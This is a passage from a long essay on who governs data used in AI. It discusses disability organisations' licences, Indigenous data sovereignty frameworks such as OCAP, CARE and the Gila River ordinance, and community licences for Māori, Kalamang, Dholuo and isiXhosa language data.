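No standard licence would have contained these lists. The Kenyan leader worried about memes, because people had taken pictures of disabled people out of context before and many of the organisation's members are children. The dwarfism organisation named wrestling, circuses and costumed characters. It had long refused to let drug companies use its material to market treatments, and its licence includes the statement "we do not wish to be altered or changed". An ethics board reviewing 400 cheerful photographs would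 probably not identify medical research as the main danger.

The ban on drug research also shows how hard it is to speak for everyone with a disability. Some parents of children with dwarfism choose drug treatment, and might be glad for researchers to have the photographs. The leader of the dwarfism organisation knew how badly members could disagree. When the organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members complained and attacked it online. It put several of them on probation, and a few were only returning about five years later. Its board decides major questions by majority vote, but members from long-established families have extra influence.

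Choksi and colleagues interviewed the organisations' leaders but not their members, so the study is evidence that an organisation can write terms, but it doesn't show whether the people in the photographs agree with them. All three leaders reported that they understood data governance better afterwards, which is encouraging, but they were answering a survey from the people who had just taught them. The organisations had also signed a paid contract that included making the finished dataset openly available, so when they started the worksheet they could choose the conditions of release but had apparently already agreed to release the dataset.

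Their licences are also legally shaky. Both organisations started from a standard licence that expressly lets users alter the material and make money from it. The Kenyan organisation added a ban on alterations, and the dwarfism organisation added a ban on use by companies. A company that ignored these clauses could argue that it had relied on the standard text, and it isn't clear whether that text or the added clauses would prevail.

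Enforcement worried the leaders more. The Kenyan leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, would have to watch for violations. The researchers could offer only the partial reassurance that people who use Hugging Face are accustomed to licences. A small charity in Kenya is unlikely to sue a technology company abroad, and may never find out that its photographs were in the training data.

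Still, the three organisations set conditions before the data became public, which nobody did for the Akimel O'odham or the defendants in Broward County. They could do this because they had the photographs, which gave each of them control over 400 pictures but no authority over disabled people in general. A drug company that respects the dwarfism organisation's ban can still photograph other willing people with dwarfism, and the organisation has no right to stop it.

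## Indigenous data sovereignty: who has authority over the data

The disability organisations could set terms for their photographs because they held them. Many Indigenous peoples make the broader claim that their right to govern themselves gives them authority over data about them, whoever holds it. If they are right, a repository that decides who may download a people's medical records is exercising authority that belongs to that people.

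### A continuing right to govern

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) defines such data to include information about a people's environment, about individuals (such as census and health records) and about the people as a whole (such as oral histories). The definition applies no matter who collected the data, so it includes a state's count of births on a reservation.

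Indigenous data sovereignty is different from privacy, which is an individual's interest in not being exposed. If a hospital removes the names from a table well enough, its patients have few privacy objections left, but their people's claim to govern the table still stands because the table still describes them as a group. Copyright does little to support that claim. It protects an author's original expression for a limited time, and a blood pressure reading is a fact with no author. Any copyright in a table of readings probably belongs to the researchers who arranged it.

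The claim to data sovereignty also goes further than group consent to a single study. Suppose a tribal council approves a diabetes study, and ten years later the researchers want to post the results as a benchmark. With group consent alone, the council has a say only if the original approval included one. Under data sovereignty, it has a say regardless, and can also ask for a copy of the data or change the rules on who sees them.

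Authority over data is more familiar when a state exercises it. The United States keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years without asking each household to agree to that period, and it wouldn't let a foreign university choose a different one.

Advocates also cite the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Carroll and colleagues point especially to Article 31. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) describes the Declaration as affirming peoples' authority over the cultural heritage in their languages, knowledge and technologies, and equates this heritage with "Indigenous data". Equating the two is easy to accept for a recorded song but harder for insulin readings, which few people would call heritage. For health records, self-government seems the better argument, since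 a government needs some health information about its citizens under its control to look after them. The Declaration is also not a treaty, so a people can enforce little of it in court.

### OCAP

The best-known early standard is OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A committee in charge of a Canadian health survey of First Nations and Inuit adopted these principles in 1998. First Nations are the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains that the committee created the principles largely because no Western law recognised a community's rights in its information.

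Suppose a hospital in Toronto holds 2,000 records from one First Nation. Under the principle of ownership, the community owns this information collectively, as a person owns their personal information. Control gives the community a say at every stage, including the destruction of the data, according to the guide *Ownership, Control*. Access means the hospital must let the community see the records and decide who else can. Possession means physically holding the data, for example on the community's own computers.

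Possession of the data may matter most in practice. A community with the only copy of a file can refuse a request without going to court. If a hospital has the file, the community has to persuade the hospital to refuse, and if the file is on a public website, people can download it without asking anyone.

The Centre registered OCAP as a trademark in 2015 after finding that researchers and others were misrepresenting it. It stresses that the principles belong to First Nations specifically and that each community may interpret them differently. To comply, the hospital therefore has to ask the community concerned rather than complete a standard form.

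### The CARE principles, clause by clause

The CARE principles apply to Indigenous peoples everywhere. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019. The letters stand for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics, and each principle has three clauses. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how a repository holding one people's diabetes data might follow each clause.

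| Clause | What it calls for | What the repository might do |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Development and innovation | Support for communities' own use of the data | Give the community a clean copy and help it to use it |
| C2: Governance and citizen engagement | Data that help communities plan and judge services | Answer questions from the community's health department |
| C3: Equitable outcomes | A fair share of any value for the community | Pass on part of any income |
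| A1: Rights and interests | Free, prior and informed consent, both collective and individual | Ask the community's government, and check what the patients agreed to |
| A2: Data for governance | Access for Indigenous nations to data they need to govern | Hand over the records on request |
| A3: Governance of data | Indigenous rules for the data and leadership in decisions on access | Let the community decide who may download the file |
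| R1: Positive relationships | Respect and trust, as the people themselves define them | Agree with the community how to stay in touch |
| R2: Capability and capacity | Data skills, jobs and equipment for the community | Pay for training or a server |
| R3: Languages and worldviews | Money for data that reflect the people's own outlook | Fund a survey that the community designs |
| E1: Harm and benefit | No stigma, with harms judged from the people's perspective | Change a title that ties the people's name to a disease |
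| E2: Justice | Attention to unequal power, with Indigenous representatives | Give the community seats on the access committee |
| E3: Future use | Planning for later uses, and a record of origin, purpose and limits | State in the description what the patients consented to |

A repository could meet much of CARE principle E3 (future use) in an afternoon, and anyone who downloaded the file would benefit. R2 (capability and capacity) and R3 (Indigenous languages and worldviews) cost money that a volunteer-run website may not have. A3 (governance of data) is the most demanding because it requires the repository to give up the final decision.

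E1 is badly worded. It defines ethical data as data that do not "portray Indigenous Peoples, cultures, or knowledges in terms of deficit". Taken literally, this would rule out an accurate count of diabetes cases, which a tribal health department needs. The clause makes more sense as a rule about how data are presented, such as what a file's title emphasises and whether its description explains the history.

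### Māori data governance

In New Zealand, advocates of Māori data sovereignty regard data about Māori people, culture and environments as a *taonga*, or treasured possession. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) summarises six principles: authority, connections, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and stewardship. Under these principles, whoever holds a dataset should leave decisions about it to Māori, keep up a relationship with the people it describes, and look after it for later generations.

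The principle of connections, *whakapapa*, conflicts with the usual approach to de-identification. Data have a kind of genealogy that links them to people and places, and users need it to interpret the data properly. US regulators treat a table as safer once a researcher has removed what links it to individuals, and removing the community's name as well would reduce stigma. Under *whakapapa*, removing that name takes away something important. Both views have merit, and a dataset could omit individuals' names while keeping a full account of the community it came from.

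In August 2026, Brown and colleagues applied these principles to universities, arguing that New Zealand's universities have no internal system for tracking Māori research data and so don't know what they hold. Their paper is conceptual and gives no survey or count, though it cites a 2023 report that found research data about Māori often fall short of Māori standards. The argument is still convincing, because nobody can govern data they don't know exist. An inventory recording where each dataset came from would be a modest first step, and AI repositories could make one too.

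### The Gila River ordinance

Tribes in the United States can also write data sovereignty into law. The Gila River Indian Community's council passed its *Medical and Health Care Research Ordinance* on 15 April 2009 by 16 votes to none. Barnaby Lewis, the Community's historic preservation officer, thinks the Havasupai blood samples prompted it. The council also had local reasons. It noted that medical researchers had failed to respect people's dignity, and its definition of research includes "longitudinal studies regarding diabetes", the kind that the NIH had begun there in 1965.

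Medical research on the reservation requires a permit from a review committee. Applicants must state who will own the data, what control participants will have over their own records, and what control the Community will have over "current and future use". They must also describe any risk to the Community's cultural, social, economic or political well-being. Federal ethics boards, by contrast, are not supposed to consider long-range effects of this kind.

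Under the ordinance, researchers propose who will own the health data, and the committee can reject their proposal. The terms the two sides agree on can become a condition of the permit. The ordinance doesn't declare that the Community owns all health data, which seems sensible because a hospital testing a drug and a student counting clinic visits might need different terms.

If the ordinance had existed in 1988, when researchers prepared the 768 records in the Pima dataset, they would have had to state in writing who could use the records later. If their permit had prohibited release without the committee's approval, giving the file to a public repository would have violated the permit. The Community's court could then have fined them up to $10,000, ordered them to stop and permanently barred them from the reservation. The ban would have been the most serious penalty, because their study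 depended on examining residents every two years.

The ordinance came about twenty years too late for this file. It covers research on materials "wherever located" if the Community has a claim to own or control them, and it applies outside the reservation as far as other law permits. But the diabetes researchers worked before permits existed, so no permit gives the Community control of the file. The Community would have to convince an outside court that it owns the records on some other ground, and US law doesn't generally let a people own facts about its members. US courts also rarely allow tribal courts to rule on what non-members do outside the reservation.

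Even if the Community won that argument, the ordinance covers only medical and health care research, so it wouldn't apply to somebody who uses the file to test a program for predicting manhole fires. Exclusion from the reservation also won't deter a programmer in Munich who has no plans to visit Arizona. Speaking to researchers about the Community's authority beyond its borders, Lewis acknowledged that "we've got no authority to stop your research". Lewis could remember only one researcher in 15 years who had dropped a project because the Community's cultural committee objected.

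Where rights may be hard to enforce off the reservation, the ordinance may require the researcher, their institution or their funder to sign an agreement about the data. An outside court might enforce a contract a university had signed even if it would not recognise a people's ownership of blood sugar readings.

A repository could also choose to follow the Community's rules without a legal duty to. In 2020 Carroll and colleagues listed the use of CARE in existing databases as a subject for further research. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's September 2025 statement, *CARE Directs Us Home*, goes further. It calls CARE a minimum standard, applies it to "previously collected data" as well as new projects, and gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist. A website that hosts the Pima dataset and wants to follow CARE should therefore write to the Gila River committee and accept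 its answer.

The website might not get a reply from the committee, as Radin found when asking for an interview. The statement has no rule for silence. CARE requires consent, and silence isn't consent, so on a strict reading the website should take the file down. But the committee never asked to manage a website's old files. According to the Gila River Indian Community's *Initial Contact Instructions*, the committee already reviews ten documents for each proposal and charges a fee to cover the cost. An institution that sends it another file to review should at least offer to pay.

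### The case for open data

In 2016 Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles, a widely used standard for scientific data. Under these principles, data should be findable, with a permanent identifier and a good description; accessible by a clear procedure; interoperable, meaning in formats that other software can read; and reusable by people who did not collect them. Many researchers also want data to be "open by default", so that anyone who wants to restrict them has to justify it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that principles like FAIR make sharing easier while ignoring history and differences in power.

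The Pima dataset shows why open data are valuable. Statisticians discovered the false zeros because they could inspect the file. If the institute had kept it private, more papers might have treated a blood pressure of zero as a measurement. With an open file, a student at a tribal college or a university in Dhaka can start work today, whereas committees that review access requests are slow and tend to trust applicants they already know. Nobody can predict who will find something useful in a dataset, so any restriction will probably prevent some discoveries. Taxpayers have often paid for the data, and people with the same disease elsewhere could benefit from them.

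The more serious worry is that governments hide bad news. Suppose a tribe runs its clinic badly and patients' blood sugar gets worse every year. An outside researcher might notice this in the records, but if the council can block publication, the patients may never hear about it. Few people would trust the governments in Washington or Ottawa with that power, and it isn't obvious why a small government would use it better.

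Defenders of data sovereignty usually reply that governing access doesn't require closing the data. As Brown and colleagues note, FAIR requires the conditions of access to be clear but doesn't require the data to be open. AI-READI, a US dataset on type 2 diabetes built for AI research, already works this way. According to the AI-READI Consortium's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024), users must log in through a verified identity system, accept a licence and promise to do only research related to type 2 diabetes. That last condition would have ruled out the work on manholes. The project has approved 539 requests, so the rules don't seem to have deterred everyone.

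For stricter control, a tribe could keep the test records on its own server, let researchers submit their programs, and send back only the scores. As in DARPA's early competitions, researchers couldn't tune their methods to the test data because they wouldn't see it. They would also find fewer errors in the data, but the tribe could let a few of them inspect the records.

These arrangements address most of the arguments for open data, but not the worry that a council could hide failures. A council has more reason to hide problems at its own clinic than AI-READI's gatekeepers, who are researchers. The best protection is probably to give the decision to an office that politicians can't easily overrule, as careful states do with official statistics. The risk of censorship is a good reason to limit a council's power over findings about its own work, but a weak reason to give outsiders control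 over everything else.

### Enforcement, recognition and mixed datasets

A common criticism of CARE is that nothing happens to people who ignore it. Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles*, adapted from a 2026 blog post, tells staff and students who handle Indigenous data to "be aware of and follow" the principles, but mentions no check or penalty. A university can publish a page like this without changing anything else. Warren-Mears, in *Principles and Models for Data Sharing Agreements*, calls even tribal ownership of research data "an ideal to which many researchers and communities aspire". The criticism is fair, but it applies to most ethical principles until somebody writes them into a permit, a contract or the conditions of a grant. CARE is useful as a list of what to put in those documents.

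Peoples whom no state recognises have more difficulty controlling their data. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes. A people it does not recognise usually has no reservation from which to exclude researchers and no court that others will obey. Carroll and colleagues hold that Indigenous peoples keep their right to self-determination even when states restrict it, so in principle an unrecognised people has the same claim as the Akimel O'odham. In practice, like the disability organisations, it can set terms only for data it holds.

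If recognition by a state doesn't settle who counts as a people, something else has to, and two rival groups may both claim to speak for the same people. Leaving the decision to the people doesn't help when the dispute is about who the people are. The alliance's 2025 statement suggests that communities without their own rules can use CARE as a framework, which gives a repository guidance on what to do but doesn't identify whom to ask.

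A different question is who has authority over datasets that include both tribal citizens and other people. Bear Don't Walk, McLester-Davis and Trinidad argue in *Rectifying Genocidal Data Stewardship* (2025) that tribal governments have authority over all data from their citizens and all data collected on their lands. This would cover a Gila River citizen's records at a Phoenix hospital, and data collected on the reservation about a nurse from Ohio who lives there. If the Phoenix hospital had 100,000 records, 300 of them about citizens of twelve tribes, and each tribe's council could veto any use of the whole dataset, one refusal would also stop research on the other 99,700 records.

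The hospital may not know which records to ask about. Health statistics often rely on self-reported race, as in KFF's *Key Data on Health and Health Care*. But being American Indian is also a legal and political status, and people can report that race without being citizens of any tribe.

A reasonable compromise would be to give each tribe authority over any analysis that singles it out, and the right to have its citizens' records left out of a public release, but no veto over the rest of the file. No compromise is needed for the Pima dataset. Every record in it comes from one people and it is named after them, so it is hard to think of a benchmark where the claim to authority would be stronger.

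### Tribes that cannot get their own data

Many tribes struggle to get data about their own people, Nada Hasanein reported for the news service Stateline in 2025, though debates about data sovereignty often focus on keeping outsiders away from data. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who later helped write the CARE principles, needed birth and death rates for six tribes as a doctoral student and found that many were impossible to get. The sociologist Desi Small-Rodriguez described a "one-way data highway" from tribal governments to federal agencies, because tribes must report data to receive grants but often get none back.

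Syphilis can kill a baby before or soon after birth, and tribal babies have the highest rate of the disease. For years, local health departments refused to give syphilis data to the Great Plains Tribal Epidemiology Center, which tracks tribal health in four states. In 2024, after the centre asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help, one of those states, South Dakota, agreed to share cases as soon as doctors report them. A 2021 federal investigation found that some officials at the CDC and the Indian Health Service did not realise that the law required them to share data with such centres.

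Officials often gave privacy as a reason for withholding data from tribes. The concern has some basis. In a tribe of 650 people, a clerk at the tribal health office might recognise a patient from her age and diagnosis, while a programmer in another country would not. Some patients may reasonably prefer that the programmer see their records. But the health department of a small rural county has the same problem, and it gets the data because it has a duty to stop outbreaks and rules about confidentiality. A tribe with similar duties and rules should get the data too.

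A policy that only restricted data would miss much of what tribes want. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues argue that state and federal agencies should share data with tribes by default, and OCAP and CARE both include a right of access. In January 2025 the Tulalip Tribes, in Washington State, signed an agreement that lets them take some data directly from the state's disease reporting system, the first agreement of its kind in the state. The Akimel O'odham might want something similar from the institute that has decades of their medical records. A usable copy of those records would be far more useful to their health department than control over the 768-row benchmark table.

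### Native-run repositories

Some Native scientists have built repositories on tribal land, which gives tribes the possession that OCAP calls for. The Native BioData Consortium (2025), a non-profit, keeps biological samples and data on the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation in South Dakota, where the tribe makes law. It describes its collection as the first Indigenous genomic repository in North America located in a sovereign Native nation.

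In December 2023 the NIH awarded Stanford University and the consortium $9 million for a repository of tribal health data (Buffalo's Fire, *In landmark decision NIH awards $9 million for Indigenous Tribal Data Repository*, 2023). In February 2024 work began on a network of servers that would let researchers share Covid-19 data while each nation's data stayed within its own jurisdiction, according to the consortium's director, Joseph Yracheta, on the Center for Genetics and Society's website. Most of the data were ordinary survey answers, such as age, education and number of vaccinations.

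Yracheta's slides, *Indigenous Peoples Leading Science and Controlling Repositories* (2026), describe how the consortium wants to manage access. Tribal nations have the final authority. A website would show participants and tribal officials who is using the data, for which project, with whose approval and until when. Researchers would use the same site to request new projects. This is close to the dynamic consent that the Gila River study could have offered its patients, but it also requires a government's permission. The slides don't give figures for how many researchers or participants have used the system.

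The main weakness is funding. ICT's *South Dakota tribes seek restoration of federal support* reports that tribes have asked the government to restore funding for the consortium's work. Even a tribe with full legal authority over a server can lose the use of it if nobody pays for the electricity. Small-Rodriguez argues that the federal government owes tribes this support under its treaties. That may be right, but relying on federal support leaves tribes' control of their data dependent on the government from which they want independence.

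### AI-READI and the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe

AI-READI is a good test of whether a new AI dataset can put these ideas into practice. The NIH funded it, and its developers describe it as "ethically sourced" and planned from the start to make the data FAIR. The Native BioData Consortium lists a place on the project's ethics team on its *Research & Innovation* page.

AI-READI's *American Indian Engagement*, an undated page, questions whether individual consent and the Common Rule are adequate for AI research. It says the project will work with the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe towards adding tribal participants. Under this plan, the tribe would be able to change how data is collected and would keep authority over all tribal data. This is close to what CARE requires, and much more than anyone offered the Akimel O'odham.

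The public dataset released in November 2024 covers 1,067 people, whom the consortium counts as Hispanic (224), Asian (247), Black (291) or White (305). These four groups include everyone in the release, so there is no separate group for American Indians, although some participants may have Native ancestry. All the participants came from three university sites, according to *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design*, a paper that uses the data.

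*A Manual of Procedures* (Matthies, Edberg and colleagues, April 2026) again lists three sites, in Birmingham, Seattle and San Diego. Their recruitment targets add up to about 3,990 people out of a project target of 4,000, which leaves almost no room for a tribal site.

The project has not explained what became of the plan. The tribe may have declined, which would be an exercise of its authority rather than anyone's failure. The two sides may have run out of time, since the project had four years in total and a tribal agreement can take a long time to negotiate. Or the tribe may have collected data and kept them, so they would not appear in a public release.

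Developers who test a program on AI-READI can't find out how well it works for Native people with diabetes as a group. The Pima dataset, whose subjects are all Akimel O'odham women, can still be downloaded without a login.

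## Language data and licences written by communities

People speak a community's language on the radio, print it in school books and post it online for anyone to read, so the community cannot keep it on its own server as a tribe can with its medical records. Several communities have tried to control how AI developers use their languages by writing licences for recordings and datasets. The best-known example comes from a Māori radio station in New Zealand.

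### How a language differs from a medical record

Each row of the Pima dataset describes one woman, so it makes sense to ask whether she agreed to its use. A Māori speaker can agree to a recording of her voice, but the words and grammar in it are not hers alone. A few words can be credited to individuals. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) report in *IKTRACE* that their Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic wanted elders to get credit for new words they had coined in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect.

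A lot of language data is also public already, often because the speakers wanted it to be. A radio station broadcasts interviews so that as many people as possible will hear them, whereas the Gila River records would have stayed with the researchers if nobody had released them. Someone who objects when a company downloads those interviews has to object to what the company does with them, since the interviews were never secret.

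Speakers may also badly want the technology, and refusing to share language data can deprive them of it. The Akimel O'odham had no particular use for a program that predicts manhole fires, but people trying to save a language can use software that understands it. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 conference paper by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, puts the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000, after more than a century of efforts to replace the language with English. Māori speakers have asked for captions and for transcripts of old recordings. Many of them also live much of their lives online. *Teaching the machines to speak*, in the National Indigenous Times, quotes a Māori broadcaster on small children who pick up a phone first thing in the morning. If the phone responds only to English, the children have one more reason to speak English.

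### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Since the 1990s it has broadcast interviews with elders who are native speakers of Māori, and it has kept the recordings. The station wanted speech-to-text software to make this archive easier to use. Such software learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts, and very few of these existed for Māori.

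According to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article by NVIDIA, the chip company whose software the station uses, staff first explained the project to elders, won their support and recorded them reading phrases aloud. The station then ran a public campaign, and in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. They gave their recordings under a licence that limits the use of the data to the benefit of Māori people. A small radio station was thus able to ask for permission and get it in less than two weeks. Developers who take data from the web often argue that asking is impractical, and they may be right for a large language with no trusted institution.

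Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the person said. If a speaker says 50 words and the transcript has three wrong words, one missing and one extra, the rate is 5/50, or 10%. Duncan and colleagues trained their first model on nearly 400 hours of speech, and over successive versions the error rate on the station's own test fell from 27% to 10%. The most recent published figures, in *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), are 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. At 92%, the transcript of a one-hour interview of 7,500 words would contain about 600 mistakes. Somebody still has to correct them, but that is much faster than typing the whole interview.

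### What the Kaitiakitanga licence permits and forbids

*Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship. A guardian, or *kaitiaki*, looks after something on behalf of others and can't treat it as private property. The concept suits the Māori language, which Kukutai (2024) describes as legally a *taonga*, or treasured possession, of the Māori people. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) connects guardianship with data sovereignty.

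The terms of the Kaitiakitanga licence vary between Te Hiku Media's products. When people use Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings they share. It may use them to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and help to revive the language. When people upload a recording to Kaituhi, a transcription tool, they remain its guardians and may share it within their own organisation. Te Hiku Media also forbids anyone to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that ban, a company could upload thousands of hours of audio, collect the transcripts and train a competing program on them.

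Outsiders can use the station's data and tools if their intentions fit Māori customs, protocols and values, according to *AI Reflections*, a Canadian university guide by UBC Indigenous Initiatives. This test is much vaguer than the terms of an ordinary licence and gives the station a lot of discretion. The station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*).

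The station can also change the licence, which it says will evolve "as we see fit". People who recorded phrases are therefore relying more on their trust in the station than on fixed terms. That is reasonable with a broadcaster they have listened to for thirty years. But if the station closed and another organisation took over the recordings, contributors would be left with a promise about values that a court might find hard to interpret.

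It is also debatable whether one station should be guardian of recordings in a language that belongs to many tribes. Duncan and colleagues thank five tribes, all from the far north, for their support. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, writes that the language "is not owned by one person, one Iwi or Māori" (an *iwi* is a tribe), and wants everyone to use it everywhere. Taiuru also supports licences, having proposed five new ones based on Te Hiku's. The two positions are compatible if anyone may speak and teach the language but particular recordings have guardians.

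Keegan, a university researcher, has chosen different guardians for a model that speaks Māori in the voice of a woman named Katipa. Keegan has not released the model publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes. This seems right for a synthetic voice, because anyone with the model could make it say things she never said, and her relatives would have to listen to them. It is less clear how the tribes will pay to run it. A Wellington company donated the web hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

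### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had used for its first model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on the station's behalf in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they asked where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work". OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment.

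Someone who posts a Māori lesson online presumably hopes that strangers will learn from it, and nobody needs permission to learn a language by listening to the radio. But few people who posted recordings before 2022 could have expected a company to copy them into a product that others would build on. OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings, so it is unclear whose they were. Some may have come from people who would be delighted, and others from archives whose owners had refused to sell.

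In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the website Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori data. Another participant answered that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model, and suggested a setting that stops Whisper from selecting Māori as its output language. That would hide the problem without removing anything the model had learned, and would take the tool away from any Māori speakers who liked it. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku then wrote that the station wanted to know what the data were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them, but didn't want access to them. OpenAI could answer these questions without retraining Whisper.

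Te Hiku also had reason to worry about quality. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports that the best version had a word error rate of 38.5% for Māori on a standard test, compared with 4.2% for English. Captions with that many mistakes are of little use to a fluent speaker and worse for a learner, who can't tell which words are wrong. However, these results are from 2022, and the objection weakens as models improve.

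Jones told Chandran that it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should speak Māori. On this view, even a flawless Māori Siri would be wrong if Apple built it without permission. This is the data sovereignty claim again, and it is harder to defend for a language than for medical records. A Māori family in Sydney that wants to talk to its phone in Māori has as good a claim to the language as a family in Kaitāia that doesn't want Apple to have it. Jones's argument is much stronger for the station's own recordings, which people gave for a stated purpose.

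### Two tests of Māori speech recognition

Whisper's 38.5% comes from FLEURS, a benchmark of sentences that people read aloud in about 100 languages. The sentences come from Wikipedia extracts that professional translators translated into each language. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori part as they would a student's work, and gave it a poor mark. Some of the grammar was at beginner level and followed English word order. The translator had described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional heaviness. The sentences mentioned Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. There seemed to be only four readers, and two of them pronounced the language badly.

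The station made its own benchmark, Te Taumata, mostly from interviews and conversations.

| | FLEURS (Māori part) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |

One part of Te Taumata contains the speech of four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little English. The station gives this part priority because it wants to restore the way they spoke. As the station's model improved on the four elders' speech, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. A researcher who looked only at FLEURS would have concluded that the project was failing.

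Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the station's benchmark has its own biases. It favours the Māori of the far north, and it has more male than female speakers, partly because men do most of the talking at the gatherings where the station recorded bilingual speech.

Te Hiku does not publish Te Taumata, to protect the community's sovereignty over its language, but it works with other developers of Māori speech recognition who contact the station. Because Te Taumata is unpublished, outsiders can't confirm the 10% error rate or check the transcripts for mistakes, as statisticians did when they found the false zeros in the Pima dataset. But the station already runs models from OpenAI and Meta on Te Taumata and publishes the scores, and it could do the same for anyone who sends it a program.

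### Kalamang and the grammar book

Fewer than 200 people, all in one part of Indonesia, speak Kalamang. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used a grammar of the language to test whether an AI model could learn to translate it from a single book. Kalamang hardly appears on the web, so a good translation is much better evidence that the model learned from the book than it would be with French, since models are trained on enormous amounts of French text.

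*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested which parts of the grammar book helped models translate. It compared giving models the whole book, only the example sentences with their translations, and only the remaining text. In the translations it discusses, the examples sometimes did more than the linguist's explanations to help a model get the grammar right. This affects who has a claim on the test, because the linguist wrote the explanations but the example sentences in a grammar usually come from speakers. If the examples are the most useful part, the speakers contributed more to the benchmark than the book's author credit suggests.

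The same paper shows how much researchers need speakers to check the results. None of its authors spoke Kalamang, so they could not judge the quality of translations into the language. Scoring by computer can also penalise a sensible translation. Kalamang has a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she", and when a model wrote "He/She" in English, it lost marks because the reference translation used only one of them.

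Asking such a small community for permission is feasible because researchers could talk to most of the adults, which they couldn't do with speakers of Arabic. An honest request would have to mention that researchers benefit if Kalamang stays rare online, while its speakers may want the opposite. If speakers began to post stories and lessons, future models' training data would include the language, and a high score on the test would no longer show that a model had learned from the book. Speakers might also reasonably ask whether anyone plans to turn the test into a translator they can use.

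### The Nwulite Obodo and Esethu licences

African researchers have written licences that are meant to be more open than Te Hiku's but still place obligations on rich users. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino led the work on one of these, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), they argue that standard open licences are unfair because they treat all users alike. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company get the same permission, but only the company has the computers and engineers to make the most of it.

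The Nwulite Obodo licence inspired a second one, Esethu, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) published Esethu with ten hours of isiXhosa speech. The details of the Nwulite Obodo licence in the table come from *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski's (2026) study for the Mozilla Foundation.

| | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
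|---|---|---|
| First dataset | Speech in Dholuo, from Kenya | Speech in isiXhosa, from South Africa |
| Who may use the data | Anyone who gives credit and shares adaptations on the same terms | Anyone for non-commercial use, and companies by separate agreement |
| Who pays | Users in high-income countries | Companies that are not African |
| What they pay | Money or another benefit, such as training or computing power | A fee, which must be spent on new African language data |
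| Who decides | The data provider, ideally together with the speakers | The organisations that made the dataset |

The Dholuo project, at Maseno University, gave contributors unusual influence. Dholuo's roughly five million speakers could not all vote, but people who had helped create the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence. In the disability projects described earlier, the organisations' leaders made that decision. The speakers of isiXhosa seem to have had less say. Rajab and colleagues write that ownership should remain with native-speaking communities, but the extracts they publish from the commercial agreement mention only two contracting parties. The eight people who recorded the speech received fair pay, but that doesn't give them any control.

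Both licences separate rich users from poor ones in ways that produce odd results. The Nwulite Obodo licence relies on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. As Tarkowski points out, China isn't on the list, so one of the world's largest AI companies might owe the Dholuo speakers nothing, while a small college in Portugal would owe them something. Lelapa AI's licence separates Africa from everywhere else. That covers Chinese companies, but a start-up in Bangladesh also has to pay. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. A multinational's Kenyan subsidiary might argue that it meets the first condition.

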